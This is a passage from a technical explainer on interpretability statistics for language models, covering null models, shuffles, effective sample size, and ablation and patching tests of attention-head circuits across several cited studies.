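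The scrambled networks scored highly because images with similar pixels produce similar activity in the early layers of almost any network. Cui and colleagues made a table of the similarities between the images themselves and used regression to remove its effect from each network's similarity table. This works like a partial correlation, with pairs of images as the samples. The scrambled networks' score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72.

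Cui and colleagues also tested whether the score could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the original score identified either none or 28% of the trained pairs, depending on how they had made the random networks. The adjusted score identified all of them. In the last two blocks, neither score identified any. Cui and colleagues suggest that the effect of the input may not be additive in deep layers, which would make the regression less useful there.

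Researchers can also remove too much when studying language models. Prompts about the same country are similar partly because of their content, so regressing out all similarity between prompts would remove some of what the researcher wants to study. Regressing out only specific nuisances is safer, for example with a table that records which prompts share a template.

### Random networks and the dead salmon

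A scrambled network can also serve as a null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely run their whole analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

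The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with randomised weights. Some of its internal activity correlated significantly with whether film reviews were positive or negative, again without a correction. The same mistake would be easy to make with co-activation, because even a small model has thousands of pairs to test.

Correcting for the number of tests removes such errors, but a result can be far better than chance and still reveal little about what the model has learned. In the paper, classifiers trained to detect sentiment from each layer of the trained BERT all did much better than guessing. But when the analysis was repeated on 100 randomly initialised copies, no layer of the trained model was significantly better than the random copies, because even a random network passes on information about which words a review contains.

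To calculate a p-value, the researcher repeats the analysis on B random networks and counts how many give a result at least as large as the real one:

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

Researchers can also randomise only part of a network. In a test of whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, the paper kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and the activations after the random layers still explained about 38%. In a study of capitals, units could therefore correlate because the names of neighbouring countries have similar embeddings, even if no later layer has learned anything about geography.

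For co-activation, though, a fully random network is often too weak a null. Training teaches a model to respond to layout as well as content, and it also seems to produce the massive activations on the first token. Two units that have learned to respond to "Answer" could correlate far more strongly than any pair in a random network. Exceeding this null shows that the correlation depends on training, but not that the units share a circuit for finding capitals.

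*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research that found apparently interpretable SAE features even in randomly initialised transformers. A researcher who uses such a transformer as the null should train a new SAE on it and repeat every later step, including the grouping.

### Shuffling items within a format

A null that takes less compute keeps the trained model and shuffles the data. In the earlier example of pooled templates, units A and B were uncorrelated within each template but correlated at 0.5 overall, because both were more active on the second template. Suppose each template has 50 countries.

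If the researcher shuffles B's activations over all 100 prompts, the shuffled correlations centre on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The real correlation is five standard deviations higher and looks significant. If the researcher instead shuffles B's activations only among prompts with the same template, B keeps its higher average on the second template. The shuffled correlations then centre on about 0.5, and the real one is not unusual.

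Shuffling countries within a format preserves the effect of the format, much as neuroscientists' shuffle predictor preserves the effect of a stimulus by shuffling trials of that stimulus.

When the same countries appear in every format, the researcher should use the same shuffled order in each. For example, B's activations for France could be paired with A's for Kenya in all ten formats. Shuffling each format separately destroys B's consistency across formats and makes the null too narrow. If both units respond almost entirely to the country, 50 countries in ten formats provide about 50 independent observations, not 500. The correct null then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, but separate shuffles would give about 0.04.

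This shuffle doesn't preserve the effects of name length or frequency, because these are properties of each country's name. If units correlate because of either one, their correlation will exceed the null. To preserve the effect of length, the researcher can swap countries only with others whose names have the same number of tokens.

### Groups chosen for their correlation

A researcher who has sorted units into groups may want to know whether they are better than random groups. The obvious null is a *random partition*, which divides the same units into groups of the same sizes. The researcher compares the average correlation within the real groups with the average within the random ones.

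But the real groups will almost always score higher in this comparison, even if the data are pure noise, because the clustering method selected them for their high correlations.

One solution is to compare the groups with random partitions on held-out countries and formats. Another is to shuffle the data as above and repeat the clustering each time, so that the groups in the null are also chosen by clustering. For single pairs, the researcher can record the highest correlation in the whole network after each shuffle and accept only correlations in the original data that exceed nearly all of these maxima. This needs perhaps a thousand shuffles, whereas dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of pairs and testing each pair separately would need more than 200,000.

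The random groups should also match the real ones in layer and activity level, because units in the same layer read the same residual stream and very active units may correlate with many others. To match them, swap units only within a layer and only with units of similar activity. If the real groups still have higher correlations on new data, layer and activity level are unlikely to explain the difference.

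### How many observations a text contains

Correlations over tokens need one more correction because neighbouring tokens are not independent. A unit that responds to a paragraph's topic may stay active for many tokens, so each new token adds little information. A unit's *lag-one autocorrelation*, ρ, is the correlation between its activity on one token and its activity on the next.

Suppose that both units have the same ρ and that the correlation between tokens k places apart is ρᵏ. If the units are unrelated, the variance of their correlation over N tokens is approximately

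(1/N) × (1 + 2ρ² + 2ρ⁴ + 2ρ⁶ + …) = (1/N) × (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²)

For N independent observations, the variance would be about 1/N. The *effective sample size* is therefore

N(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)

With 200 tokens and ρ = 0.9, the effective sample size is 200 × 0.19/1.81, or about 21. Chance correlations then have a standard deviation of about 0.22 instead of 0.07. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore only 1.4 standard deviations from zero, which happens often by chance, whereas treating all 200 tokens as independent would put it more than four standard deviations away.

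If the two units have different autocorrelations, the product of those autocorrelations replaces ρ². A unit that varies independently from token to token therefore does not reduce the effective sample size, even if the other unit changes slowly. The formula overestimates the effective sample size for units that follow position, because their activity drifts along the whole text and keeps distant tokens correlated. It is also unreliable for features that rarely fire, where the number of times both features fire matters more than the number of tokens.

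A fair null pairs A's activity in one text with B's activity in another text of the same length, token by token, across many pairs of texts. This preserves each unit's slow changes and response to position, whereas shuffling the tokens would destroy the autocorrelation and make the null too narrow. The calculation is the same as inter-subject functional correlation, with different texts in place of different listeners. Because the texts differ in content, any correlation that remains on average comes from position or shared layout, and the correlation within a single text has to exceed it.

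## Switching off a co-active group to see whether it matters

Suppose two attention heads correlate across countries in every prompt format, and the correlation exceeds a fair null even after controlling for the length and frequency of the countries' names. The heads may still do unrelated things, like the earlier subject heads that promote "Paris" and "French". More statistical controls won't rule this out, because the heads' common input is now the country itself. Regressing out the country would remove the entire cross-format correlation, whether or not the heads share a circuit.

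Ablation tests whether the model can still name capitals without the heads. As in the experiments of Deng and colleagues, a drop in performance shows that the group matters as a whole, but not that its members affect one another.

### Procedure and controls

The researcher chooses a group of heads using one set of prompts and predicts what switching it off will damage. If the prompts were about capitals, the researcher might predict that the right capital will become less probable for held-out countries and formats. The researcher then switches off the whole group and measures the change on the held-out prompts. Because removing any few heads can do some harm, the researcher repeats the test with many random groups of the same size.

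The random groups should have as many heads in each layer as the co-active group, because layers differ in how much they contribute to the output (Xu 2026, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*). *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang 2026) compared random heads chosen with and without this layer matching in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model had to finish a repeated sequence of four words. Huang picked the five heads whose removal did the most damage on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. Four of the five were in the first two layers. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind did as much damage, so layer explained only a small part of the effect.

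Huang averaged the effects of removing heads one at a time, so 1,000 random control groups took little compute. Removing several heads together can have a different effect, so testing a group this way requires a new run of the model for each control group. Five control groups are too few, because even a group that does more damage than all five gets a p-value of (0 + 1)/(5 + 1), or about 0.17, by the formula given earlier for random networks. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 control groups.

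Researchers should also report more than one metric. Accuracy can't fall below zero, and near 100% it can stay the same while the model becomes less confident. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's addition problems right and 99.5% of the copying problems, but log-probability could still change in both. *Loss* is the negative log-probability of the right token, so it rises when the model gets worse. Some researchers also report the *logit* of the right token, the raw score the model converts into a probability.

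Zeroing a head at the wrong point in the computation can invalidate the test. An attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads before adding them to the residual stream, so the researcher has to zero a head before this mixing. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of the mixed output instead. Its estimates of how much each head mattered had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two sets of estimates had no top-five heads in common.

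### Five groups of co-active heads

Xu tested three models in the study of co-active attention heads mentioned earlier. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are *dense*, meaning they use all their weights for every token. OLMoE-1B-7B is a *mixture of experts*. Each of its layers has 64 alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token.

Xu used two sets of 2,000 examples. In the synthetic set, each example is a string of random tokens in which some token A is followed by B and then appears again at the end, so the model should predict B. The natural set consists of positions in ordinary text where the correct next token has already appeared.

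For each example, Xu recorded the largest share of attention each head gave to a single token, and counted the head as active if this share was above the head's own median. Xu fitted an Ising model to these on/off values, clustered the heads by their couplings, and chose one group per test. Xu then zeroed the group's output and compared the result with those for five random groups. The table gives the changes, with z-scores in brackets.

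| Model and text | Heads | Loss before | Change in loss | Change with random groups (mean ± SD) | Change in accuracy, in points | Change in logit of right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | 9.47 | +1.85 (+1.83) | +0.60 ± 0.69 | −0.75 (−1.97) | −1.57 (−2.68) |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | 9.92 | +2.69 (+2.05) | +1.47 ± 0.60 | – (−1.16) | −0.64 (−2.06) |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | 6.03 | +1.44 (+36.4) | −0.12 ± 0.04 | −17.4 (−50.6) | −4.88 (−50.9) |
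| Pythia, natural | 9 | 5.96 | +0.05 (+1.95) | −0.24 ± 0.15 | −6.8 (−9.9) | −3.00 (−52.5) |
| OLMoE, natural, inside its stratum | 22 | 4.20 | −0.65 (−5.64) | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −1.7 (−0.22) | −1.52 (−2.97) |
| OLMoE, natural, outside its stratum | 22 | 7.65 | −1.25 (−12.94) | −0.20 ± 0.07 | +1.2 | +0.24 |

Removing any of the four dense-model groups raised the loss, and Xu counts all four as passes, though the second only as a weak one. The second group's 25 heads made up 45% of the heads in the seven layers they were spread over, and removing them raised the loss 72% as much as removing every head in those layers. The first group's five heads are all in OLMo's first layer, and removing them raised the loss slightly more than removing all 16 heads in that layer (1.85 against 1.78).

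### Why 36 is not a larger effect than 2

The z-score for loss is the group's change minus the average change for the random groups, divided by the standard deviation of the random groups. For OLMo, the difference before dividing is 1.44 − (−0.12) = 1.56 on natural text and 1.85 − 0.60 = 1.25 on synthetic text. These differences are similar, but the random groups on natural text happened to have almost the same effect as one another, so their standard deviation was 0.04, compared with 0.69 on synthetic text. With a standard deviation of 0.69, the natural-text z-score would have been about 2.3 instead of 36.

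A standard deviation computed from five values is also very uncertain. If the controls follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the z-score of 36 could have been between 13 and 60. This uncertainty matters more for the three loss results with z-scores near 2, because a t-test that allows for having only five controls gives them one-sided p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

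### How far to trust the dense results

The synthetic tests are hard to interpret because the intact models could barely do the task. Xu's earlier paper, which introduced the synthetic examples, drew the tokens from 9,900 possibilities. A model that guessed evenly among them would have a loss of ln 9,900, or about 9.2, which is lower than either intact model's loss. OLMo got 20 of the 2,000 examples right before ablation and 5 afterwards. Twenty is well above chance, so OLMo does copy occasionally, but too rarely to show how ablating the heads affects that ability.

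After ablation, the losses were 11.3 and 12.6. A uniform guess over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the models' vocabularies would have a loss of about 10.8. The ablated models were therefore confidently wrong, which general disruption could also cause.

In the synthetic tests, the controls at least came from the same layers as the group. For Pythia, however, Xu had only 31 heads in those layers to draw from after excluding the group's 25. Any two sets of 25 drawn from 31 heads share at least 19, so the five controls overlapped heavily and their standard deviation was probably too small.

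In the natural-text tests, the controls came from all the remaining heads. The OLMo group lies entirely in the first two of 16 layers, but a random group of ten would contain on average fewer than one head from those layers. Early heads may matter more in general because every later layer builds on their output. The fall in accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4% is large enough to show that OLMo needs these ten heads, but not that they matter more than ten other heads from the first two layers.

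Xu chose the groups using head labels as well as co-activation. Xu had already labelled many heads by what they mostly attend to, such as the first token, the previous token or the current one. Xu chose the number of clusters that best matched these labels, then favoured groups whose labelled heads had the same label. This makes a group more likely to have a recognisable role. A useful comparison would be to ablate heads that share a label but are not co-active. Xu also ablated only one group per test, so it is unknown how many of the other clusters would have passed.

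Some of the co-activation in the natural text may also reflect token position, which Xu did not control for. The model made its predictions at positions ranging from the 21st token to the 255th. A head with more tokens to attend to will often give each a smaller share of its attention, so the largest share could shrink in many heads at once as the position increases.

### The group whose removal helped

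OLMoE's heads showed no clear groups on natural text at first. Agreement between the clusters and the labels was 0.006, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xu suspected that heads are coupled differently depending on which experts the router picks, so he sorted the examples by similar routing into four sets and clustered the heads again within each. In one set of 637 examples, agreement rose to 0.191. When the examples were instead divided at random into four sets, the best agreement averaged 0.085 over ten divisions, with a standard deviation of 0.035. The 0.191 result was 3.05 standard deviations above that average.

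Removing a group of 22 heads from this clustering nevertheless lowered the model's loss, by 0.65 inside the stratum and 1.25 outside it. If the heads had formed a circuit for the examples in the stratum, removing them should have raised the loss, mostly inside the stratum.

The 3.05 measures how well the clusters in a stratum match the labels, and only two of the 22 heads had a label, so it isn't evidence that these heads mattered. Even for testing that match, ten random divisions can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

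Xu concludes that the heads mostly add noise, but the choice of examples could also explain the result. Every right answer in the natural set was a token that had already appeared, and some language models have heads that suppress repetition. Removing such heads would help on these examples but might hurt performance on ordinary text. This could also explain why removing random groups lowered the loss on average in every natural-text test. *Causal Head Gating* sorts attention heads by whether they facilitate a task, interfere with it or are irrelevant to it. A group that interferes with one behaviour can still be a circuit for another.

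### When the metrics disagree

For Pythia on natural text, the logit of the right token fell by 3.00, with a z-score of −52.5, but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu thinks that later layers partly rebuilt what the group had contributed, and recommends the logit as the main metric. The formula for loss suggests a simpler explanation. If sₖ is the logit of token k, then

loss = ln Σ exp(sₖ) − s(right token)

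Lowering every logit by 3 reduces both terms by 3, so the loss and all the probabilities stay the same. In this test the first term must have fallen by 2.95, so the ablation lowered the logits of competing tokens almost as much as the correct token's logit. A fall in one logit is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost any information.

Accuracy is more informative than the logit here, because lowering all logits equally doesn't change which token ranks first. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the nine heads probably do matter. The logit has the same weakness for the OLMoE group. Removing that group lowered the right token's logit by 1.52 inside the stratum, which Xu's criteria would count as damage, but the loss improved.

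Xu also tested heads at earlier stages of training and found that their attention patterns poorly predicted the effect of removing them. In OLMo, removing the heads that would later attend to the first token reduced accuracy even before they began attending to it. In Pythia, removing heads that already attended strongly to the previous token did no harm at one stage and even improved the loss.

### What to put in a head's place

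Zeroing a head removes more than its response to the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of models trained to reason, explains that zeroing removes both the head's average output and the variation around that average, while *mean ablation*, which substitutes the average, removes only the variation. *Resample ablation* substitutes the head's output on another prompt.

The choice between setting activations to zero and setting them to their average matters most when a model relies on a constant value. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set massive activations to zero in OLMo 7B, and its perplexity on encyclopedia text rose from 7.14 to more than 15,000. When they set the activations to their average instead, perplexity stayed at 7.14. The model's performance therefore depended on these activations being present, but not on their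 varying with the text. Zeroing had little effect in some other models, such as Phi-4.

Setting ordinary units to zero and replacing them with their average values often give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B reduced its performance on school mathematics problems by 41% with zeroing and 36% with averages, compared with about 6% for five random heads. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the damage from the two methods across grammatical tasks correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models whose units have averages near zero, but at 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages are far from zero. Most of this field's evidence on circuits comes from GPT-2 small, so the choice of method needs particular care there.

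An average can also be a value that never occurs, such as 5 for a unit whose activation is always 0 or 10. If a later unit responds only when the first exceeds 8, it never responds to the average. With resampled values, it responds about as often as usual, but on the wrong prompts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resampling as probably the most principled method for this reason.

The prompts that supply the replacement activation determine what the ablation removes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across those prompts. Ablation can therefore remove content while keeping format. In the earlier example, the unit's activation was 6 for France and 0 for Kenya in statements, and 8 for France and 6 for Kenya in questions. The table shows the options for replacing the 6 on the statement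 about France.

| Replacement | New value | What the replacement changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including the overall average |
| Average over all prompts | 5 | Content, format and their interaction |
| Average over statements | 3 | Content and interaction |
| Kenya as a statement | 0 | Content and interaction |
| France as a question | 8 | Format and interaction |

Mean ablation can preserve information about token position in the same way. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate average for each position, so a unit that tracks position still tracks it after ablation.

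### Compensation and opposition

A group can matter even if removing it does no damage, because other units may compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by the damage from removing each alone, and a known backup ranked above another non-primary head only 60% of the time. When they ranked the heads by how much more each mattered once the primary heads were gone, this rose to 94%. If a researcher already knows some of the heads for a behaviour, it is worth testing a new group both with those heads intact and with them removed.

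Compensation can build up as a researcher removes more heads. In Pythia 410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) successively removes ten heads that retrieve earlier tokens. The backup heads contribute more and more, and by the tenth removal the heads that suppress copying have almost stopped suppressing it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds partial compensation in Pythia 1B, one of the models that Xu used, but mainly for heads in later layers. Xu's natural-text group in that model is in the first four layers, so this result only weakly supports Xu's idea that the model rebuilt the group's output.

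Some apparent compensation comes from neurons that already opposed a group's effect before it was switched off and oppose it less afterwards. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal. The study gradually moved these neurons' activations from the value for a true statement towards the value for a matching false one, or the reverse, rather than switching the neurons off. Many later neurons had opposed the verdict in the intact model, and their opposition weakened in proportion to the signal. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B went from lowering the margin in favour of the right verdict by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. A neuron that acts only as a backup would have stayed at its usual level until the signal was weak enough.

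Removing a whole co-active group can hide the effects of its members. A neuron that opposes another responds to that neuron's output, so the two may well be strongly correlated and end up in the same group. If one adds 3 to the model's margin and the other subtracts 2, removing both changes the margin by only 1. Researchers should therefore also remove members of the group separately.

Ahmad and colleagues show that zero, mean and resample ablation remove different amounts of the signal, depending on the prompt. Two studies that ablate the same neuron may therefore weaken its signal to different degrees, or even reverse it.

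### Patching between formats

Removing units that carry only format can also raise the loss. Suppose a group encodes only that the next word should be a name. Without the group, the probability of the correct answer, "Paris", might fall from 80% to 20% and that of "Rome" from 0.8% to 0.2%. The loss would rise by ln 4, or about 1.4, although "Paris" would still be 100 times as likely as "Rome". Comparing the probability of the correct capital with those of other capitals would reveal this unchanged ratio, which the total loss does not show.

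*Patching* separates content from format more directly. The researcher copies a group's activations from one prompt into the model's run on another. For the statement about France, there are three useful sources:

- France as a question changes only the format. If the group carries only the country, the answer should stay the same.
- Kenya as a statement changes only the country. If the group carries the country, the answer should move towards "Nairobi".
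- Kenya as a question changes both. If the answer still moves towards "Nairobi", the model can use the group's information about the country in a format other than the one it came from.

The first source is also a control for the third, because a patch can raise the probability of many answers at once. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why this control is needed. One head in Qwen2.5 7B seemed essential for arithmetic with clock times, and restoring its activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablation. Copying the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying it from another subtraction prompt raised that log-probability by 1.338. The head evidently carried something about the prompt in general rather than the instruction to add.

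Swapping activations can also show that an apparent difference is superficial. As one test of their differently connected copying circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped internal activations between prompts with common tokens and prompts with rare ones, and found that the activations were interchangeable.

A group that responds consistently across formats may still have little effect. Opiełka and colleagues repeated their search for influential heads in Llama 3.1 70B, this time patching activations from one prompt format into another. In all six combinations of formats, the five most effective heads included at least one found in the original search, and usually three or four. None of these top five heads was ever among the five that represent a relation most similarly across formats.

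A cross-format correlation favours units with stable representations, so it could lead a researcher to heads that represent the content well but do little to produce the answer. The evidence is weaker for patches from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts, where the best head raised the probability of the right answer by no more than 0.02. The heads with stable representations can steer the model when the prompt already contains intact examples of the task, so a failed patch doesn't prove that the model never uses them.

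## Whether a recurring circuit is specific to its task

A group of heads that correlates across prompt formats may not be specific to naming capitals, even if ablating it stops the model from naming them. The model might need the same heads to add two numbers, and only testing the ablated model on a second task can rule this out. A group that fails to recur is also hard to interpret, since a model can sometimes do the same computation with different parts.

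### Parts that every task needs

Much of the evidence on recurrence comes from *attribution methods*, such as edge attribution patching (EAP). These methods estimate how much patching a unit would change the model's score for the right answer. They take the difference in the unit's activation between a normal prompt and an altered one, and multiply it by the gradient, which is how steeply the score changes with that activation.

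Li and Subramani used two such methods, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP), which calculate the gradient differently. They tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard multiple-choice science questions. They defined each prompt's circuit as the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores, and each task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of its 1,000 prompt circuits.

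The circuits were very consistent across prompts. A task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. On average, the models lost an extra 56% of their original accuracy when a task's EAP-IG circuit was switched off, compared with when the same number of random heads and MLP blocks were switched off. For RelP circuits, the extra loss was only 11%.

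However, ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy on a task fell when they ablated its own circuit, then subtracted the average fall when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. This *specificity gap* averaged 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under RelP. Mean ablation gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

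The gaps are small because the circuits share many components. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen of them were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the model's components. In the Gemma models, a typical prompt's circuit included at least 20 of the 26 MLP blocks, and the task circuits for Boolean logic and name completion were identical. A model without most of its MLPs probably can't do any task well. If two ablations both reduce accuracy to almost zero, the gap between them will be almost zero even if one does much more harm, so differences in accuracy may understate how specific the circuits are.

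A few components were more specific to addition. When Li and Subramani ablated only those that appeared in all 1,000 addition circuits but not in all the circuits of another task, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. None of the other five tasks had a comparable set.

Components can also recur before a model can do a task. Li and Subramani followed OLMo 2 1B through its training on about 4 trillion tokens. Components recurred most consistently within the first 32 billion tokens, when accuracy was still near chance on four of the six tasks, so they were not solving those four tasks.

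The three heads common to all the circuits in Llama 3.2 3B suggest what general-purpose parts can look like. From the last token of the prompt, one head sends 76% of its attention to the first token, so it acts as an attention sink. Another attends to whatever carries the task. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in name completion. In a study of capitals, such a head might well attend to the country in every format, so it could pass a cross-format test and an ablation test without being specific to capitals. (These figures come from only 16 prompts per task.)

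### Neurons, features and templates

Individual neurons gave almost the opposite result. Under EAP-IG, the neurons that recurred in at least half the prompts made up a median of 3.9% of each prompt's circuit, but the average specificity gap was 29.4 points. Low recurrence is expected if many neurons respond to particular content. For example, the sums 47 + 63 and 12 + 25 require the same operation on different digits, so they may need partly different neurons.

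SAE features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. In the name-completion task, 256 features recurred in at least half the prompts, yet switching them all off left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead switched off the top 10% of features for each prompt, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20. They conclude that the recurring features encode the template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

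This is good evidence that features can recur without being necessary, but the comparison is uneven because each prompt's own set contained roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features. The recurring features also can't respond to the template alone, because the method scores only features whose activation differs between a prompt and its altered version, and here the altered version kept the template and swapped the names.

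Answer format seems to affect circuits of heads and MLP blocks as well. Under RelP, the circuits for the colour questions and the science questions had a Jaccard similarity of 0.46 to 0.86, compared with an average of about 0.38 for all pairs of tasks. The two kinds of question require different knowledge, but both are answered with a letter. The parts the circuits share may help the model choose that letter, but a researcher who studied only the science questions could mistake them for a mechanism for recalling science.

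Circuits differed more between attribution methods than between tasks. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average similarity of 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. If each circuit has 24 components, two circuits share about 9 components in the first case and 17 in the second. A group of co-active heads may therefore match a published circuit poorly just because the researchers who found that circuit used a different attribution method.

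### Different connections, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the opposite problem, circuits that look different but may work the same way. They had five Pythia models continue sequences of random tokens such as A B C D … A B C, where the right answer is D. Each sequence drew its tokens from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, except in a control condition that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, using a method that starts with the whole model and removes connections that barely affect its predictions.

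The similarity between circuits is only weak evidence that the models have specialised circuits for different bands. Jaccard similarity ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, and circuits from the same band were more alike than circuits from different bands. But the average difference was at most 0.032, which is comparable to the variation from repeating the extraction on the same band. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare tokens were also bigger, which seemed to suggest specialisation.

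To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the other bands and replaced the signals on all connections outside the circuit with those from altered prompts. Many circuits did better on other bands than on their own. But transfer wasn't equal in both directions. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for rare tokens were 92.1% accurate on common tokens, while circuits for common tokens were 71.7% accurate on rare ones. The researchers attribute the difference to circuit size, because the larger circuits contain most of what the smaller ones use.

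In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. Those found in all five recovered much less, from 67% in Pythia 160M to 14% in Pythia 1.4B.

Redundancy could explain this difference. Suppose either of two connections can carry the same signal, and the extraction method keeps one of them at random in each condition. The chance that it keeps the same one in all five conditions is 1 in 16, so a core limited to connections that appear in all five will usually contain neither. But one of the two must appear in at least three conditions, so the majority core always contains a working connection. A researcher who keeps only units that recur in every prompt format could similarly discard parts the model needs.

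Another of their tests may be less informative than it looks. They added each band's "specific" connections to the core, the connections common to all five conditions. The accuracy gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band's own prompts. But in every model, the gain on the band's own prompts equals the entire difference between the core and the full circuit. This suggests that the added connections included some that several bands share, which would make the gain on other bands unsurprising.

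Repeated extractions are stronger evidence that different connections can do the same job. In Pythia 1.4B, 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the data used to find the others. Low overlap between circuits from two prompt formats is therefore weak evidence of two mechanisms, unless circuits repeatedly extracted from one format overlap much more.

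Bayat Makou and colleagues could not show that their tests can tell different mechanisms apart. They tried to produce a different mechanism by reversing the copying task, but the model they tested got every example wrong. Their results also cover only one simple task in one family of models, so circuits for capitals could well be more specialised.

A further difficulty is that co-activation studies group units, not connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the core in Pythia 1.4B with a more lenient method, which kept every outgoing connection from any component in the core. Accuracy rose by 85 percentage points, because information could flow through connections that the extraction had removed. Keeping whole heads can therefore show that a group of heads is enough for a task, but not which connections between them the model uses.

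### Overlap and transfer between tasks

Transfer between tasks can also reveal similarities that overlap misses. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared five formal tasks with five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, depend mainly on grammar or word meaning, while functional tasks, such as naming capitals, depend on knowledge or reasoning. For each task, the researchers used EAP-IG to find the smallest set of top-scoring connections that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

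The median Jaccard similarity between the circuits for two tasks was only 0.11. It was slightly higher between two formal tasks (0.15), but even the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had a similarity of 0.43. Every circuit included all the MLP blocks, which supports Li and Subramani's finding that tasks share them. But the overlap between whole components was also low, so the higher overlap in Li and Subramani's study can't be due only to comparing components instead of connections. The two studies used different tasks and different rules for circuit size, and either could explain the difference.

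Hanna and colleagues then ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and calculated its *cross-task faithfulness*:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the intact model's performance on the second task, m_C is the performance when only the first task's circuit has its normal signals, and m_∅ is the performance when every signal comes from an altered prompt. F is 1 if the circuit recovers all of the model's performance and 0 if it contributes nothing.

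The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. Between tasks of different kinds it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which kind supplied the circuit. The formal tasks formed their own group when Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by how well each circuit performed them, but not when they clustered them by overlap. This suggests that the formal tasks share some computation despite using mostly different connections.

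The shared part is small, since a score of 0.11 means a circuit typically recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on the other task. Larger circuits tended to transfer better, and a circuit can score well by leaving out parts that oppose the right answer. But the separation between the two kinds of task was clearer when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole components and with neurons, so it doesn't depend on one way of defining a circuit.

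### One head with different inputs

The same attention head can recur across prompts while the mechanism that feeds it changes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, a method that traces a separate circuit for each prompt. When a head attends from one token to another, ACC++ splits the head's input into the signals that earlier components wrote. It then removes the most influential signals until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become connections in the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote them.

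In GPT-2 small, the circuits for name completion depend on the order of the names. Head L9H9 copies the right name in both orders, but its inputs differ greatly between them. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and L9H9 uses this mark to find it. When the right name comes first, the mark would point to the wrong person, and L9H9 relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

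L9H9 might therefore have a high cross-format correlation with other heads that copy names, but correlate with the heads that feed it in only one name order. A researcher who averaged over both orders could find the name-copying heads at the end of the circuit but miss the earlier heads that feed L9H9.

These descriptions of the signals are tentative because a language model wrote them. For 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, another model could match the description to suitable texts significantly more often than to random ones. The two mechanisms could also be compatible even though their inputs differ. A researcher could test this by running the circuit for one name order on prompts with the other, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with frequency bands.

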